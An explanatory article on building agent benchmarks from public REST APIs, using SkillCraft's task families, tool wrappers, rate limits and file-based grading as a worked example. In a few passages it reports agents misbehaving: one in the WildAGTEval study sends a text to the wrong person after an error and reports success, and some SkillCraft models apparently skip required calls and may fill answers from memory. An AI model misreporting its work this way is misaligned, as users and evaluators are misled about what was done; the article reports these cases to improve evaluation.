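# Designing benchmarks for LLM agents from public REST APIs: multi-step task families, difficulty tiers and partial-credit scoring

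## What is an agent benchmark built on public web APIs?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it declares the task done. Many benchmarks place the agent in an environment the researchers built, such as a mock online shop or a copy of a software project. Others use existing public web services, which anyone can query for data such as weather forecasts, cocktail recipes or earthquake records. The benchmark's builder wraps these services as tools, writes tasks that take many calls to complete, and scores the file the agent produces at the end of each task. This saves a lot of work because other people collect the data and run the servers, but much of the difficulty in designing these benchmarks comes from the builder's lack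 of control over the data.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example with 126 tasks in 21 families, nearly all of them on public web services. One of those services is enough to explain the basic vocabulary.

### One request and its reply

An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules by which one program can request something from another. A REST API is a web service that programs query by sending requests to fixed addresses over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Genderize, which SkillCraft uses for a family of tasks about names, is about as simple as such a service gets. It predicts from a first name whether the bearer is male or female. Following Genderize's *API reference*, a program takes the service's address, adds `?name=peter` to the end, and sends a GET request, the kind of HTTP request that only reads data. The server returns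 this:

`{"name": "peter", "gender": "male", "probability": 1.0, "count": 1346866}`

The format is JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled values that both programs and people can read. The last two values give the share of records that match the prediction and the number of records it is based on. If a name has no usable records, the `gender` field is `null`. This is a valid reply, but a careless grader or agent can easily confuse it with an error.

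An endpoint is an address in an API that returns one kind of data or performs one action. Genderize has a single endpoint. The reference page *Cat Facts API* documents three for the cat-trivia service behind one of SkillCraft's task families, which return a list of breeds, a random fact and a list of facts.

Most public services also set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a user may send in a given period. Open-Meteo's *Free Weather API* allows 10,000 free calls a day for non-commercial use. Genderize includes in every reply the quota for the current period, the part of it that remains, and the seconds until it resets. A program that exceeds the quota gets an error with the status code 429. Other errors give more useful information. If a request to Open-Meteo's *Weather Forecast API* contains the misspelt variable `tempeture_2m`, the server returns a short JSON object with the status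 code 400 and a reason that includes the misspelt word. A program would normally stop there, but an agent can read the reason, correct the spelling and try again.

### The agent loop

A language model outputs text and cannot send an HTTP request, so an ordinary program has to send requests to the service for it. Suppose a builder wraps the Genderize request as a tool named `predict_gender`, with one parameter, `name`. The program puts the tool's name, description and parameters in the model's input, next to the task. The model then outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and the value `peter`. The program sends the real request, adds the JSON reply to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then output another call or finish.

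Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, describe this cycle as thought, action and observation. In their example, a user wants the list of Japanese holidays for the following year. The model first outputs a thought (it needs the holidays for 2024), then an action (a call to `getHolidays` with the country and the year). The observation is the reply with the list, and the model then writes its answer.

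Feedback from its environment separates an agent from a chatbot. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot as confined to its conversation with a person, while an agent acts on an outside system and receives signals from it, including error messages. The survey covers environments made of code repositories, websites, operating systems and games. A set of read-only web APIs is a much simpler environment than any of these. It has no screen, and the agent's actions change nothing in it. That makes it easy to build on but limits what the benchmark can test.

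Every reply stays in the model's input, so the input grows with each call. Chen and colleagues observed that long runs can fill the model's capacity until it loses track of earlier results or the goal. In SkillCraft, the agent ends a run by calling a tool named `claim_done`. If it never does, the surrounding program stops the run after 150 turns or 60 minutes and grades whatever exists by then.

### A complete task: the cat-breed encyclopedia

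In the easiest variant of SkillCraft's cat family, the agent receives a prompt to write encyclopedia entries for three breeds (Persian, Siamese and Maine Coon). For each breed, it must collect a basic profile, the other breeds from the same country, and the breeds with a similar coat. It must then add summary statistics over all three breeds and save everything in `cat_encyclopedia.json`.

The agent has five tools. `breed_profile` takes the name of a breed, `breed_relatives` takes a country and `breed_coat_family` takes a type of coat. `write_file` saves the result, and `claim_done` ends the run. The prompt contains no countries or coat types, so the agent should call `breed_profile` first and use values from the reply in the next two calls. If nothing goes wrong, the agent makes three calls for each of the three breeds, one to save the file and one to end the run, for a total of eleven.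 A grading program then gives the file points for things like valid JSON and correct fields, and counts the task as solved if the file earns at least 90% of the points.

The prompt describes the three data tools as three API endpoints, but the Cat Facts service has only one endpoint for breeds. It returns a list with each breed's name, country, origin, coat and pattern. All three tools probably filter that list in different ways. A tool in this kind of benchmark can therefore process an endpoint's data as well as fetch it.

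Chen and colleagues printed two successful runs of a sibling variant that had the same three breeds but slightly different tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made three calls for the Persian, repeated them for the other two breeds, wrote the file and called `claim_done`. The run used about 760,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a large number for such a small task, presumably because the model reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 began by writing a short script to process a whole breed at once. The script ran, but it returned a warning each time that two fields were missing, and the agent needed eight more operations to repair the file. That run used about 1.5 million tokens.

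### What SkillCraft measures

SkillCraft studies the difference between those two runs. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can form a reusable sequence of tool calls, which the researchers call a Skill, and whether agents apply it when it helps. They think most existing benchmarks cannot show this, because those benchmarks fix the set of tools and record only whether the agent solves each task. A saved sequence would also bring no benefit in a task of two or three calls, so they built long tasks that repeat the same few calls for one item after another.

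Each model attempted the tasks in a base mode, with only the ordinary tools, and in Skill Mode, where it could also save scripts that chain several tools, look them up and run them on new inputs. A task that required five calls for each of five cocktails shows the intended benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved one script, ran it once per cocktail, and finished with 213,222 tokens. On the same task, DeepSeek-V3.2's scripts failed with syntax errors, and its run used 1.14 million tokens and failed.

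Across the whole set, Skill Mode had a larger effect on token use than on success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 109 of the 126 tasks in the base mode and 114 in Skill Mode, while its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. Those averages cover only tasks the model solved in both modes, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the runs where a bad script did the most damage.

SkillCraft's tasks are easy to separate from its question about Skills. The task prompts are identical in both modes because the additional tools appear only in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede every task. Without those tools, SkillCraft is a conventional benchmark on public APIs, with 21 task families of six variants each, in subjects from food to earth science. Larger variants have more items and more calls per item, and a program scores the agent's file. SkillCraft is a good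 worked example because other builders can copy this part.

Builders should copy this design with some care. The tasks are repetitive because the researchers wanted something worth automating. A family that repeats the same calls for every breed tests bookkeeping and persistence at least as much as planning, so a builder interested in planning would want tasks where the next call is less predictable.

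### How such benchmarks arose

The first large collections of APIs for language models date from 2023, and several were used as much for training models as for testing them. For ToolAlpaca, Tang and colleagues picked 500 services at random from public-apis, a community list of more than 1,400 web services. ChatGPT wrote documentation for each service from its short description, and a language model made up the services' replies, so none of the APIs had to work. The method yielded 3,938 examples with more than 400 tools at little cost, but answers based on made-up replies cannot be checked against real data.

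*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 53,190 real APIs from RapidAPI, a commercial marketplace, and kept 16,464 after discarding those that returned errors or were otherwise unreliable. ChatGPT wrote instructions for sampled combinations of APIs, then searched for a chain of real calls that would fulfil each one. The agent could end a run by calling one of two functions, one for giving a final answer and one for giving up, much as a SkillCraft agent now calls `claim_done`. The resulting collection, ToolBench, remains a standard reference, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) features it as an example of large-scale tool use. *StableToolBench* (2024) aimed to make this kind of large benchmark stable.

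Smaller test sets involved more human work. RestBench, released with *RestGPT* (2023), has 157 tasks on two services, the film database TMDB and the music player Spotify. Its solutions take one to four calls, averaging 2.3 for TMDB and 2.6 for Spotify, so even SkillCraft's easiest tasks are several times longer. Another 2023 collection, also named ToolBench, has 795 instructions. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a weather service and a cat API among this ToolBench's domains, so today's benchmarks are not the first to cover such subjects.

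The next change was to connect models to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. With MCP, benchmark designers don't each have to invent their own format. Some operators now publish the tools themselves. Genderize, for example, offers the same predictions through a plain API and an MCP server, according to its *Documentation*. Chen and colleagues count six test suites built on MCP, including MCP-RADAR and LiveMCPBench, both from 2025. They object that tasks in these suites often stay within one application and start from a simplified state.

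### Checking the calls or checking the result

Early benchmarks often scored the calls themselves. Each RestBench task comes with a correct sequence of API calls, which a grader can compare with the agent's. In its RestBench experiment, *OptiSeq* (2025) had models output only a list of API names, without sending requests to any server. Such a test is quick and repeatable, it works when the service is offline, and a wrong entry in the list shows where the mistake is.

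Most tasks can be solved correctly with more than one sequence of API calls. Genderize accepts up to ten names in one request, so an agent can look up three names with three calls or with one. Open-Meteo likewise accepts several locations at once. A grader that expects three calls would fail an agent that made only one. Qin and colleagues concluded that they could not fix a correct path for each of their test instructions, because an instruction has endless possible solutions and the APIs on RapidAPI change over time. They instead used ChatGPT to judge whether each run succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time.

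SkillCraft grades the output file, so any sequence of calls that leads to the right values earns full marks. This is why the tidy run and the clumsy run on the cat breeds both passed. This approach suits tasks of nine or more calls, which can reasonably be completed in many ways. For services that let an agent change something, the equivalent is to inspect the service afterwards, for instance to check whether a Spotify account contains the requested playlist.

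However, a grader that checks only the file cannot determine where the values came from. A model may well have learned in training that the Siamese cat comes from Thailand, and could write that into the file without calling the API. Chen and colleagues record calls and tokens, but they use them to measure efficiency, not to decide whether a task is solved. Builders who grade by result would benefit from keeping the same log and using it to check that the agent requested the data.

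## Which public APIs can carry a benchmark?

Most public web services are poorly suited to benchmarks, and Qin and colleagues discarded more than two thirds of the APIs they collected. A builder who picks services by hand has to do the same filtering and also judge whether each service will last and whether models can produce its responses without calling it.

### How SkillCraft chose its sources

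Chen and colleagues first tried more than 60 tasks from existing agent benchmarks, such as WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites. This showed them which APIs and kinds of task worked. They then built 21 seed tasks and later expanded each into a family of six variants. Five of the seed tasks came from the existing benchmarks, twelve used web APIs that the researchers had surveyed and tested, and four used local files and data.

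SkillCraft required APIs to be reliable, stable and free of severe rate limits. Its five adapted tasks also had to be within models' ability. This is sensible in a study of efficiency, which can only compare successful runs, but it means that high success rates partly reflect the choice of tasks. The paper gives no figures for how stable an endpoint had to be or how long it was monitored, so other benchmark builders can copy the criteria but not the procedure.

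The final list has 21 families. Twenty of them use 19 public services, since two share a Dungeons & Dragons API, and the other, on DNA analysis, runs on the researchers' own code. Chen and colleagues do not explain why their count of seed tasks includes four local ones but the final list has only one.

### How the data behave

Chen and colleagues group the families by subject. How often the data change matters more to a builder, because it affects what a task can test and how hard the task is to grade.

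| Data | Task family | API | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly fixed | D&D Campaign Builder | D&D 5e API | 6 |
| Nearly fixed | D&D Monster Compendium | D&D 5e API | 6 |
| Nearly fixed | PokéAPI Pokédex | PokéAPI | 5 |
| Nearly fixed | Rick & Morty Explorer | Rick and Morty API | 5 |
| Nearly fixed | Cat Facts Collector | Cat Facts | 5 |
| Nearly fixed | Dog Breeds Encyclopedia | Dog API | 5 |
| Nearly fixed | Vocabulary Builder | Free Dictionary API | 5 |
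| Slowly changing | Cocktail Menu Generator | TheCocktailDB | 5 |
| Slowly changing | Recipe Cookbook Builder | TheMealDB | 6 |
| Slowly changing | Countries Encyclopedia | REST Countries | 5 |
| Slowly changing | University Directory | Hipolabs universities list | 5 |
| Slowly changing | Name Demographics | Genderize | 5 |
| Slowly changing | TVMaze Series Analyzer | TVmaze | 5 |
| Slowly changing | World Bank Snapshot | World Bank | 5 |
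| Constantly changing | Jikan Anime Analysis | Jikan | 5 |
| Constantly changing | GitLab Deep Analysis | GitLab | 6 |
| Constantly changing | Open-Meteo Weather | Open-Meteo | 5 |
| Constantly changing | USGS Earthquake Monitor | US Geological Survey | 6 |
| Random | Random User Database | Random User | 5 |
| Placeholder | JSONPlaceholder Analyzer | JSONPlaceholder | 7 |
| Local | Local DNA Analysis | Researchers' own code | 5 |

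The rules of Dungeons & Dragons and the statistics of a Pokémon rarely change, so a benchmark builder can work out the correct answers once and reuse them. Tasks on such data test whether an agent can finish a long series of calls without mixing up its records. According to PokéAPI's *About*, volunteers add data when new generations of the games appear, as they did in January 2023. Such an update may change how many Pokémon share a type, so questions about one named Pokémon are safer.

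Facts about countries change. REST Countries' *Changelog* lists corrected currencies for 15 countries in August 2026, and in October the service changed Nauru's name to Naoero, following a constitutional amendment. Television series gain episodes, and the World Bank adds new yearly figures. Builders can avoid most of these changes by asking about something already complete, such as a series that has ended or a country's population in 2015. A missing parameter can also make the answer to a stable question change. For example, TVmaze returns the current day's programmes if a schedule request contains no date.

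Data on weather, earthquakes and active code repositories can change within hours. SkillCraft's hardest GitLab task requires the agent to fetch the last 20 commits and the number of open issues for each of five projects, then combine these and other figures into an activity score. Two correct runs on the same afternoon could produce different files, so the builder needs a way to grade answers that expire. But these sources are also the best for testing whether an agent uses current data, because no model can have learned tomorrow's forecast in training.

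Random User generates fictional people's profiles. Each request normally returns new profiles, but a caller can send a seed (a fixed starting value) to get the same ones again. Cat Facts is only partly random, because the list of breeds used for the cat-breed encyclopedia stays the same. Random records suit sorting, filtering and summarising tasks, where the content does not matter, but graders need a seed or a log of the replies to work out the right answer afterwards.

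JSONPlaceholder serves invented blog posts, comments and users for programmers who need a working API to practise on. Its records never change and link to each other by number, so a task can test whether an agent matches comments to posts correctly without requiring subject knowledge. The service accepts requests to create or change records but does not save the changes, so it is not useful for testing actions that change data.

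### Keys, quotas and terms

One of SkillCraft's sources broke soon after the paper appeared. REST Countries released version 5 of its API in April 2026, a month after the paper's date, and has since taken versions 1 to 4 offline. According to its *Legacy API Deprecation*, every request to an old version now returns the same short error message. SkillCraft's country tools must have used one of the old versions when the paper appeared. Unless the researchers have already updated them, the tools need a new address, a key and new code to read the reply, because some field names have changed.

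The old versions of REST Countries had no keys and no limits on total use. This was a large part of the problem, although it sounds ideal for a benchmark. In the project's README, the maintainer at the time reported about 4 million requests and 120 GB of traffic a day. Matos, in *the "all" endpoints will return 400 if no fields are specified*, told users that requests for all countries at once would have to name the fields they wanted, up to ten, because he could not afford so much bandwidth again. The service later passed to a new operator. Without keys, the operator also had no list of users to warn before the shutdown. REST Countries' *API versions* gives the missing keys as one reason the old versions could not be kept stable.

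Two of the new terms in REST Countries' *Docs* are awkward for benchmarks. First, the operator disables a free account if malformed requests exceed 15% of its monthly limit of 1,000. Agents that guess at parameters could easily send more than 150 malformed requests. Second, users may store replies for up to three days but may not download the data and work from their own copy. A builder who wants to freeze the country data would need permission, although the operator invites people with unusual uses to ask.

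Genderize has also tightened its free tier. It once allowed 1,000 names a day without a key, according to the online guide *Chapter 6 API*. The limit is now 2,500 names a month, and each name in a batch counts toward it. The documentation is inconsistent about whether a key is required. Genderize's basic example still shows a request without one, but Demografix, the company behind the service, lists a key as required in its Go client library.

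Open-Meteo still requires no key. Besides the daily limit, its *Terms & Privacy* caps free use at 5,000 calls an hour and 600 a minute. Large requests count as more than one call. Under the method in *Pricing*, a request for 15 weather variables counts as 1.5 calls. The terms also treat undisclosed research at a company as commercial use, so a university group can run a weather task for free, while an AI company testing an unreleased model on the same task probably needs a paid plan. Open-Meteo publishes its server code, so builders can avoid the limits by running their own copy.

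PokéAPI asks users to cache whatever they request and permanently bans the IP addresses of those who break its fair-use policy. A benchmark builder can easily comply by downloading the project's data, which is published as static JSON files, and serving it locally. TVmaze lets users copy its index of every show page by page, under a licence that requires credit and requires adapted material to carry the same licence.

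Jikan is an unofficial API that scrapes its data from MyAnimeList, so an agent may receive an error because it has exceeded Jikan's rate limit or because MyAnimeList is limiting Jikan. Jikan also returns 0 for a missing score, which makes an unrated series look like the lowest-rated one on the site. A builder should exclude such entries or explain the convention in the tool's description.

Some API operators now address AI tools in their terms. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's *Terms of Service*, revised in November 2026, cover a free weather API that SkillCraft does not use. They require a human with authority to read and accept them, and they hold users of AI coding tools responsible for what the resulting code does. Callers may not repeat an identical request before the expiry time given in the previous reply. A benchmark that gives the same weather task to eight models would break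 that rule unless it stored the replies.

### The load of a full run

SkillCraft's load is easy to estimate because each family has three easy variants with 9 data calls each, two medium variants with 16 and one hard variant with 25. One run of a family takes 84 calls, and one run of all 126 tasks takes 1,764, of which 1,680 go to public services. Chen and colleagues report results for eight models in two modes, so their 16 runs take 1,344 calls per family. Saved scripts do not reduce this number, because a script still sends every request to the service even when the agent starts it with a single call.

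The table below compares that load with the free allowances of five services, assuming each call counts once and looks up a single name or country.

| Service | Free allowance | One run (84 calls) | Sixteen runs (1,344 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST Countries | 1,000 requests a month | 8% of the allowance | 134% of the allowance |
| Genderize | 2,500 names a month | 3% | 54% |
| Open-Meteo | 10,000 calls a day | 1% | 13% |
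| TVmaze | 20 calls per 10 seconds | at least 42 seconds | at least 11 minutes |
| Jikan | 60 calls a minute | at least 84 seconds | at least 22 minutes |

A study the size of SkillCraft's would exceed the current monthly allowance at REST Countries. Repeating every run three times to measure variation in the results would also exceed the allowance at Genderize. The two Dungeons & Dragons families share a service, which doubles the load on it. Real runs can also take more calls than planned. On the hard tasks it solved in both modes, GPT-5.2 averaged 41 tool calls in the base mode, while a run with no wasted calls needs 27, including one to save the file and one to finish.

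The burden on the operators is small by comparison. The old REST Countries received 4 million requests a day, or 1,344 about every 29 seconds, so one published comparison makes no noticeable difference to such a service. Training could, because 100,000 attempts at hard tasks from one family would send the service 2.5 million requests.

Short-term rate limits can also distort results. Jikan allows only three requests a second. A saved script sends requests as fast as the replies arrive, while an agent that makes one call per turn pauses to generate text between calls. The script is therefore more likely to hit the limit, which would make scripts look worse in a comparison of the two modes. Running many tasks in parallel can also exceed the limit. The simplest protection is a small program between the tools and the service that spaces out requests and, where the terms allow it, stores replies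 for reuse.

### Answers a model already knows

The services that are easiest to grade are often the ones whose data a model is most likely to have learned in training. Pokémon statistics, Dungeons & Dragons rules and national capitals appear on many web pages, and programming tutorials often reproduce JSONPlaceholder's records. SkillCraft probably makes this worse by using very well-known entities in its printed prompts, such as Persian and Siamese cats, Margaritas and Mojitos.

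Some agents in SkillCraft may have skipped calls that the tasks were designed to require. On the hard tasks, most models averaged between 27 and 29 tool calls in the base mode, about what the design requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20 and DeepSeek-R1 only 17, counting only tasks that the model solved in both modes. These models did not necessarily answer from memory, because one lookup can serve two cocktails in the same category and a file can pass with a few values missing. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged about ten fewer calls than the design requires, a large enough gap to justify checking its logs for each task family.

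A builder can check whether a model already knows a task's answers by running the task without the data tools. The agent gets the same prompt and can still save a file, but it has to fill in the fields from memory. If the file passes, passing the task is not evidence that an agent can use the API. The results for each field are more useful than the overall score, because the builder can keep the task and replace only the fields the model knew. Chen and colleagues describe no such test, so it is unclear how many of the 126 tasks a model could pass from memory.

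How much it matters that a model can answer from memory depends on the benchmark's purpose. SkillCraft mainly compares the same model with and without saved scripts, and the model can use its memory in both modes. A ranking of different models is more vulnerable, because a larger model may already know more of the answers, such as facts about cats. The source of an answer may not matter to a user who only wants the right one, at least until the data change.

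Builders can also choose fields that are hard to recall. Any model can produce Genderize's label for Peter, male, without calling the API, but it is unlikely to produce the number of records behind that label. Obscure entities and events after the model's training, such as earthquakes in a given recent week, help for the same reason. Recently changed facts are especially informative. If an agent writes "Nauru" where the service returned "Naoero", it either skipped the call or overrode the reply with a memorized answer. This check stops working once new models have learned the new name, so builders would need to replace such items regularly.

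## How are API endpoints turned into tools for an agent?

An agent can make only the calls its tools allow. A builder turns an endpoint into a tool by writing a wrapper, a short function that takes a few arguments from the model, sends the HTTP request and returns a reply the model can read. Small decisions in the wrapper can make a task easier or harder, and a careless one can make it impossible.

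### Wrapping one endpoint

In SkillCraft's hard GitLab task, the agent fetches each project's last 20 commits with a tool named `get_commits`. The tool has the description "Get commit history" and two parameters, `project_path` and `limit`. It presumably wraps the endpoint `GET /projects/:id/repository/commits` from GitLab's *Commits API* documentation.

A model chooses between tools by their names and descriptions. A description such as "Get commit history" is enough when there are only a few tools, but it leaves out the branch, the order of the commits and the maximum number one call can return. By default, GitLab returns commits from the project's default branch, newest first. Without these details, an agent may waste a call finding them out.

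The endpoint accepts eleven parameters, including a date range, an author and a file path. SkillCraft's tool keeps only the project and adds a limit. Each parameter that the builder leaves out removes a decision, and with it a possible mistake. A fuller definition than SkillCraft's might look like this:

```
name: get_commits
description: List a GitLab project's newest commits on its default branch, newest first.
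parameters:
  project_path (string, required): group and project, e.g. gitlab-org/gitaly
  limit (integer, 1 to 100, default 20): number of commits to return
```

Because the parameters have types, the surrounding program can reject a call that gives the word "twenty" as the limit before it sends a request. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on 28 live MCP servers, separately measures how often a model calls a tool that exists, how often its arguments match the declared types, and how often the call runs without an error.

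The wrapper then builds the request. GitLab accepts a project's number or its path, such as `gitlab-org/gitaly`, but the slash must be written as `%2F` in the URL. Otherwise, according to GitLab's *REST API*, the server returns a 404 error. The wrapper should do this encoding, because an agent that receives a 404 may reasonably conclude that the project does not exist. SkillCraft's printed prompt gives the projects' names without their group, for example "gitaly" and "cli", so either the wrapper or the agent has to add `gitlab-org/`.

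GitLab returns 20 results per page by default and at most 100. Twenty commits fit on one page, so `get_commits` needs no special handling. But the same task asks for all branches of each project. A wrapper that fetches one page would return 20 branches for a project with 300, and the agent couldn't tell that the list was incomplete, because GitLab puts the link to the next page in the HTTP headers, not the JSON.

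The wrapper can fetch every page itself, which is easier for the agent, or return a marker for the next page, which tests whether the agent continues to the end. GitLab's own MCP server uses markers: its tool for merge requests (proposed changes to a project) returns up to 100 commits, a field that shows whether more exist, and a cursor the agent can pass back to get them. A wrapper cannot simply report the total number of commits, because GitLab leaves out the headers with the totals when it returns commits.

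How a wrapper should handle an error depends on the cause. If the service is briefly overloaded, the wrapper can wait and retry without involving the agent, unless the benchmark is meant to test retrying. If the agent's input is wrong, the reply should show what to fix. GitLab's older `create_issue` tool silently drops a milestone title it cannot find, so the call would look fully successful to the agent. Its replacement, `save_work_item`, returns an error that names the missing item.

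Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) designed *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark of long tasks on simulated APIs, so that an agent can learn every requirement from the documentation or from a truthful error message. They argue that a hidden requirement rewards the wrong behaviour, because a model that guesses will sometimes succeed, while one that correctly reports that it is blocked will fail.

With messages like these, a run can succeed despite an error. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Toolathlon benchmark, reports no significant correlation between how often a model's calls failed and its overall success rate. For most models, though, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without.

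Finally, the wrapper can trim the reply. GitLab's sample reply has 15 fields per commit, and one of them, `created_at`, always repeats another. A task about commits and their authors might need only the title, author and date, so for 20 commits the wrapper could cut 300 values to 60. This saves tokens at every later turn. It also removes a possible source of error, because the sample lists "Example User" as the commit's author and "Administrator" as its committer, and an agent that sees both names might report the wrong one.

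Li and colleagues found that between 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, contained an overlong reply, and that most models succeeded less often in those runs. MCP-Bench summarizes each long reply before the agent's next step. This works for any tool, but a summary can omit a value that the task needs. A wrapper that keeps a fixed list of fields is more predictable.

### Local tools and MCP servers

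The builder then registers the function so that the model can call it. A local tool is part of the program that runs the agent, while an MCP tool runs on a separate server that lists its tools on request and can be used by any agent that supports the protocol. SkillCraft wraps its web APIs as local tools and gives the tasks it adapted from other benchmarks a common MCP interface. Both kinds of tool look much the same to the model, so the main benefit of MCP is that other people can reuse the tools.

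Existing MCP servers save work but give the builder less control. Li and colleagues found that many open-source servers had bugs or lacked tools that their tasks required, so they repaired some and wrote others, ending up with 32 servers and 604 tools. Official servers can also change over time. GitLab's server no longer lists `create_issue`, although calls to it still work, so an agent that reads the list today sees different tools from one that read it earlier. The server has a tool that returns its version number, which a builder should record with every run.

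### Saving the file and ending the run

The two tools that close a SkillCraft task, `write_file` and `claim_done`, have nothing to do with the API.

`write_file` saves the result to the location the grader checks. In the base mode, the agent has to output the whole file, which uses tokens and allows copying errors, especially when the file combines data from 25 calls. The builder can also have `write_file` check the JSON and report syntax errors so that agents can repair a broken file, but then the grader's points for valid JSON no longer separate strong agents from weak ones.

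An agent calls `claim_done` to signal that it has finished. Without such a signal, a model that outputs text but no tool call may have finished, or it may be asking a question or describing its next step. Toolathlon has a similar tool for ending a run. Wan and colleagues add two more ways to stop, `clarify` and `report_blocked`, for an agent that cannot continue. Runs that end this way do not pass, but the researchers record them separately from wrong answers.

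Wan and colleagues analysed 219 failed runs on their longest tasks, and the agent asked for clarification or reported that it was blocked in only seven of them. In 169 of the failed runs, the agent left the simulated service in the correct final state but failed because of an error in its answer, such as a missing field. Nearly all of these 169 runs came from two of the simulated services, so how often this happens depends heavily on the task.

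### How many tools, and how general?

SkillCraft has roughly one tool per endpoint, with five to seven tools for each task family. For example, the hard GitLab task asks for five kinds of information about each project and lists one tool for each kind. The agent hardly has to plan which tool to call, so the difficulty comes from the number of calls and from keeping the results in order.

Builders can make this design harder for agents by adding tools the task does not need. Li and colleagues load every tool from each server a task uses, so agents in Toolathlon see 70 tools on average. Wang and colleagues attach ten unrelated servers to each task, which adds more than 100 tools. SkillCraft's 21 families have 112 data tools in total, counting the two Dungeons & Dragons families separately. Offering all 112 in every task would test tool selection on a similar scale without new wrappers.

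APIFlow-Bench instead has seven general tools (`read`, `write`, `edit`, `search`, `execute`, `clarify` and `report_blocked`) that act on objects such as a request, a response or an API's specification. To get commits through tools like these, an agent would have to find the right endpoint in the specification, fill in the request, run it and read the reply. The builder can add an API without adding tools, so the interface stays the same from task to task. But an agent may fail because it misreads the documentation, as well as because it plans poorly.

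Models have more trouble choosing the right endpoint than with other steps. Across 19 models, Wan and colleagues measured a pass rate of 76% on tasks that mainly required choosing between similar endpoints, compared with 85% for recovering from errors, 88% for following pages of results to the end and 91% for carrying information across calls. Choosing an endpoint remained the weakest skill when they excluded groups of tasks that no model had passed.

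*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) also requires agents to find the endpoints themselves, in business tasks that span several applications. The best models scored below 10% when the paper appeared in April 2026. The tasks also include layered business rules and misleading records, so the scores don't isolate the difficulty of finding endpoints.

The third option is to let the agent write code that calls the API directly. A few lines can fetch commits for all five projects and write the file, without the model copying any values. The agent has to handle the encoded slash, pagination and errors itself, so the benchmark tests programming along with planning. It can also call endpoints the builder never considered, including ones that return the answer in bulk. With this option, the builder should send all requests through a program that logs them and enforces the service's rate limits.

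### What imperfect APIs do to success

A careful wrapper hides many of the problems that agents meet in practice. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, measured how much these problems affect agents. Its benchmark, WildAGTEval, has 86 working functions in seven areas, such as device control and information retrieval, and 300 conversations that require 3,525 calls in total.

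The researchers added eight kinds of problem to these functions. Four affect the documentation: unusual format rules, functions that are easy to confuse, calls that must happen in a certain order, and missing details such as units. The other four affect the replies: distracting notices, irrelevant content, errors that include a hint about a workaround, and complete failures. A language model rated how likely each function was to have each problem in real use, and the researchers used these ratings to create 60 scenarios.

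In the first test, the model received a conversation in which all earlier calls were correct, so that each problem could be measured separately. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models on the four problems tested this way.

| Problem | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual format rules | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Functions that are easy to confuse | 48.0% | 43.4% |
| Distracting notices | 75.3% | 73.4% |
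| Irrelevant content in replies | 59.8% | 47.0% |

The paper reports that irrelevant content lowered scores by 27.3%, but its table shows a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or about 21% of the original score. The 27.3% appears to come from dividing by the lower score. In a second test, where problems accumulated over the conversation, the paper reports an average decline of 34.3% and a maximum of 63.2%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the researchers used the same formula, that maximum corresponds to a loss of about 39% of the original score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably score higher.

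The individual failures are useful to anyone writing a wrapper. In one conversation, a recipe search returned sponsored entries among the real results. The agent listed the right recipes, but when the user asked for details of the fifth and seventh, it fetched two sponsored entries. In another, the user wanted to text the last person who had written to them. The service returned an error because only recent messages were available, and the agent should have asked for fewer messages. Instead, it sent the text to the first person in the contact list and reported success.

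Benchmark builders using public APIs can run the same kind of comparison with little extra work by writing two sets of wrappers, one that trims replies and explains errors and another that passes on whatever the service returns. The difference in success rates shows how much a model's score depends on the cleaner tools. A benchmark that uses only the cleaner set measures performance in the best case.

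### The same tasks with scripts

SkillCraft compares different interfaces on the same tasks. In Skill Mode, an agent saves scripts that call the ordinary wrappers. A script can take a value from one reply, use it in the next call and return only the final result to the conversation, so not every reply passes through the model.

GPT-5.2's token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million, which cut its average cost per task from $1.77 to $0.43. All eight models also solved more tasks in Skill Mode, with gains ranging from one task for Kimi-K2-Thinking to 17 for GLM-4.7. The models' ranking barely changed, but GPT-5.2's lead over GLM-4.7 shrank from 18 tasks to six.

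Some of the saving depends on how much the wrappers trim the API's replies. Chen and colleagues explain that raw replies fill the conversation in the base mode, while a script keeps only the necessary fields. If the wrappers had already trimmed the replies, the base mode would have used fewer tokens and the saving would have been smaller. The Skill Mode instructions also tell the agent to extract only the fields it needs for the final output.

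Chen and colleagues say they stopped any run that exceeded 1 million input tokens or 150,000 output tokens, yet GPT-5.2's successful base runs averaged more than the two limits combined. Either they did not apply the limits strictly or the figures count tokens differently. If the limits stopped some base runs early, part of the gain in solved tasks came from staying within them.

Chen and colleagues also tested a mode called Direct Exec on a subset of 48 tasks. In this mode, the agent writes a script with all values filled in, runs it once and discards it.

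| Model | Mode | Solved (of 48) | Average tokens | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Base | 45 | 1.18 million | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Skill Mode | 43 | 0.26 million | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Direct Exec | 41 | 0.06 million | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Base | 47 | 1.72 million | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Skill Mode | 43 | 0.34 million | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct Exec | 46 | 0.16 million | 5.8 |

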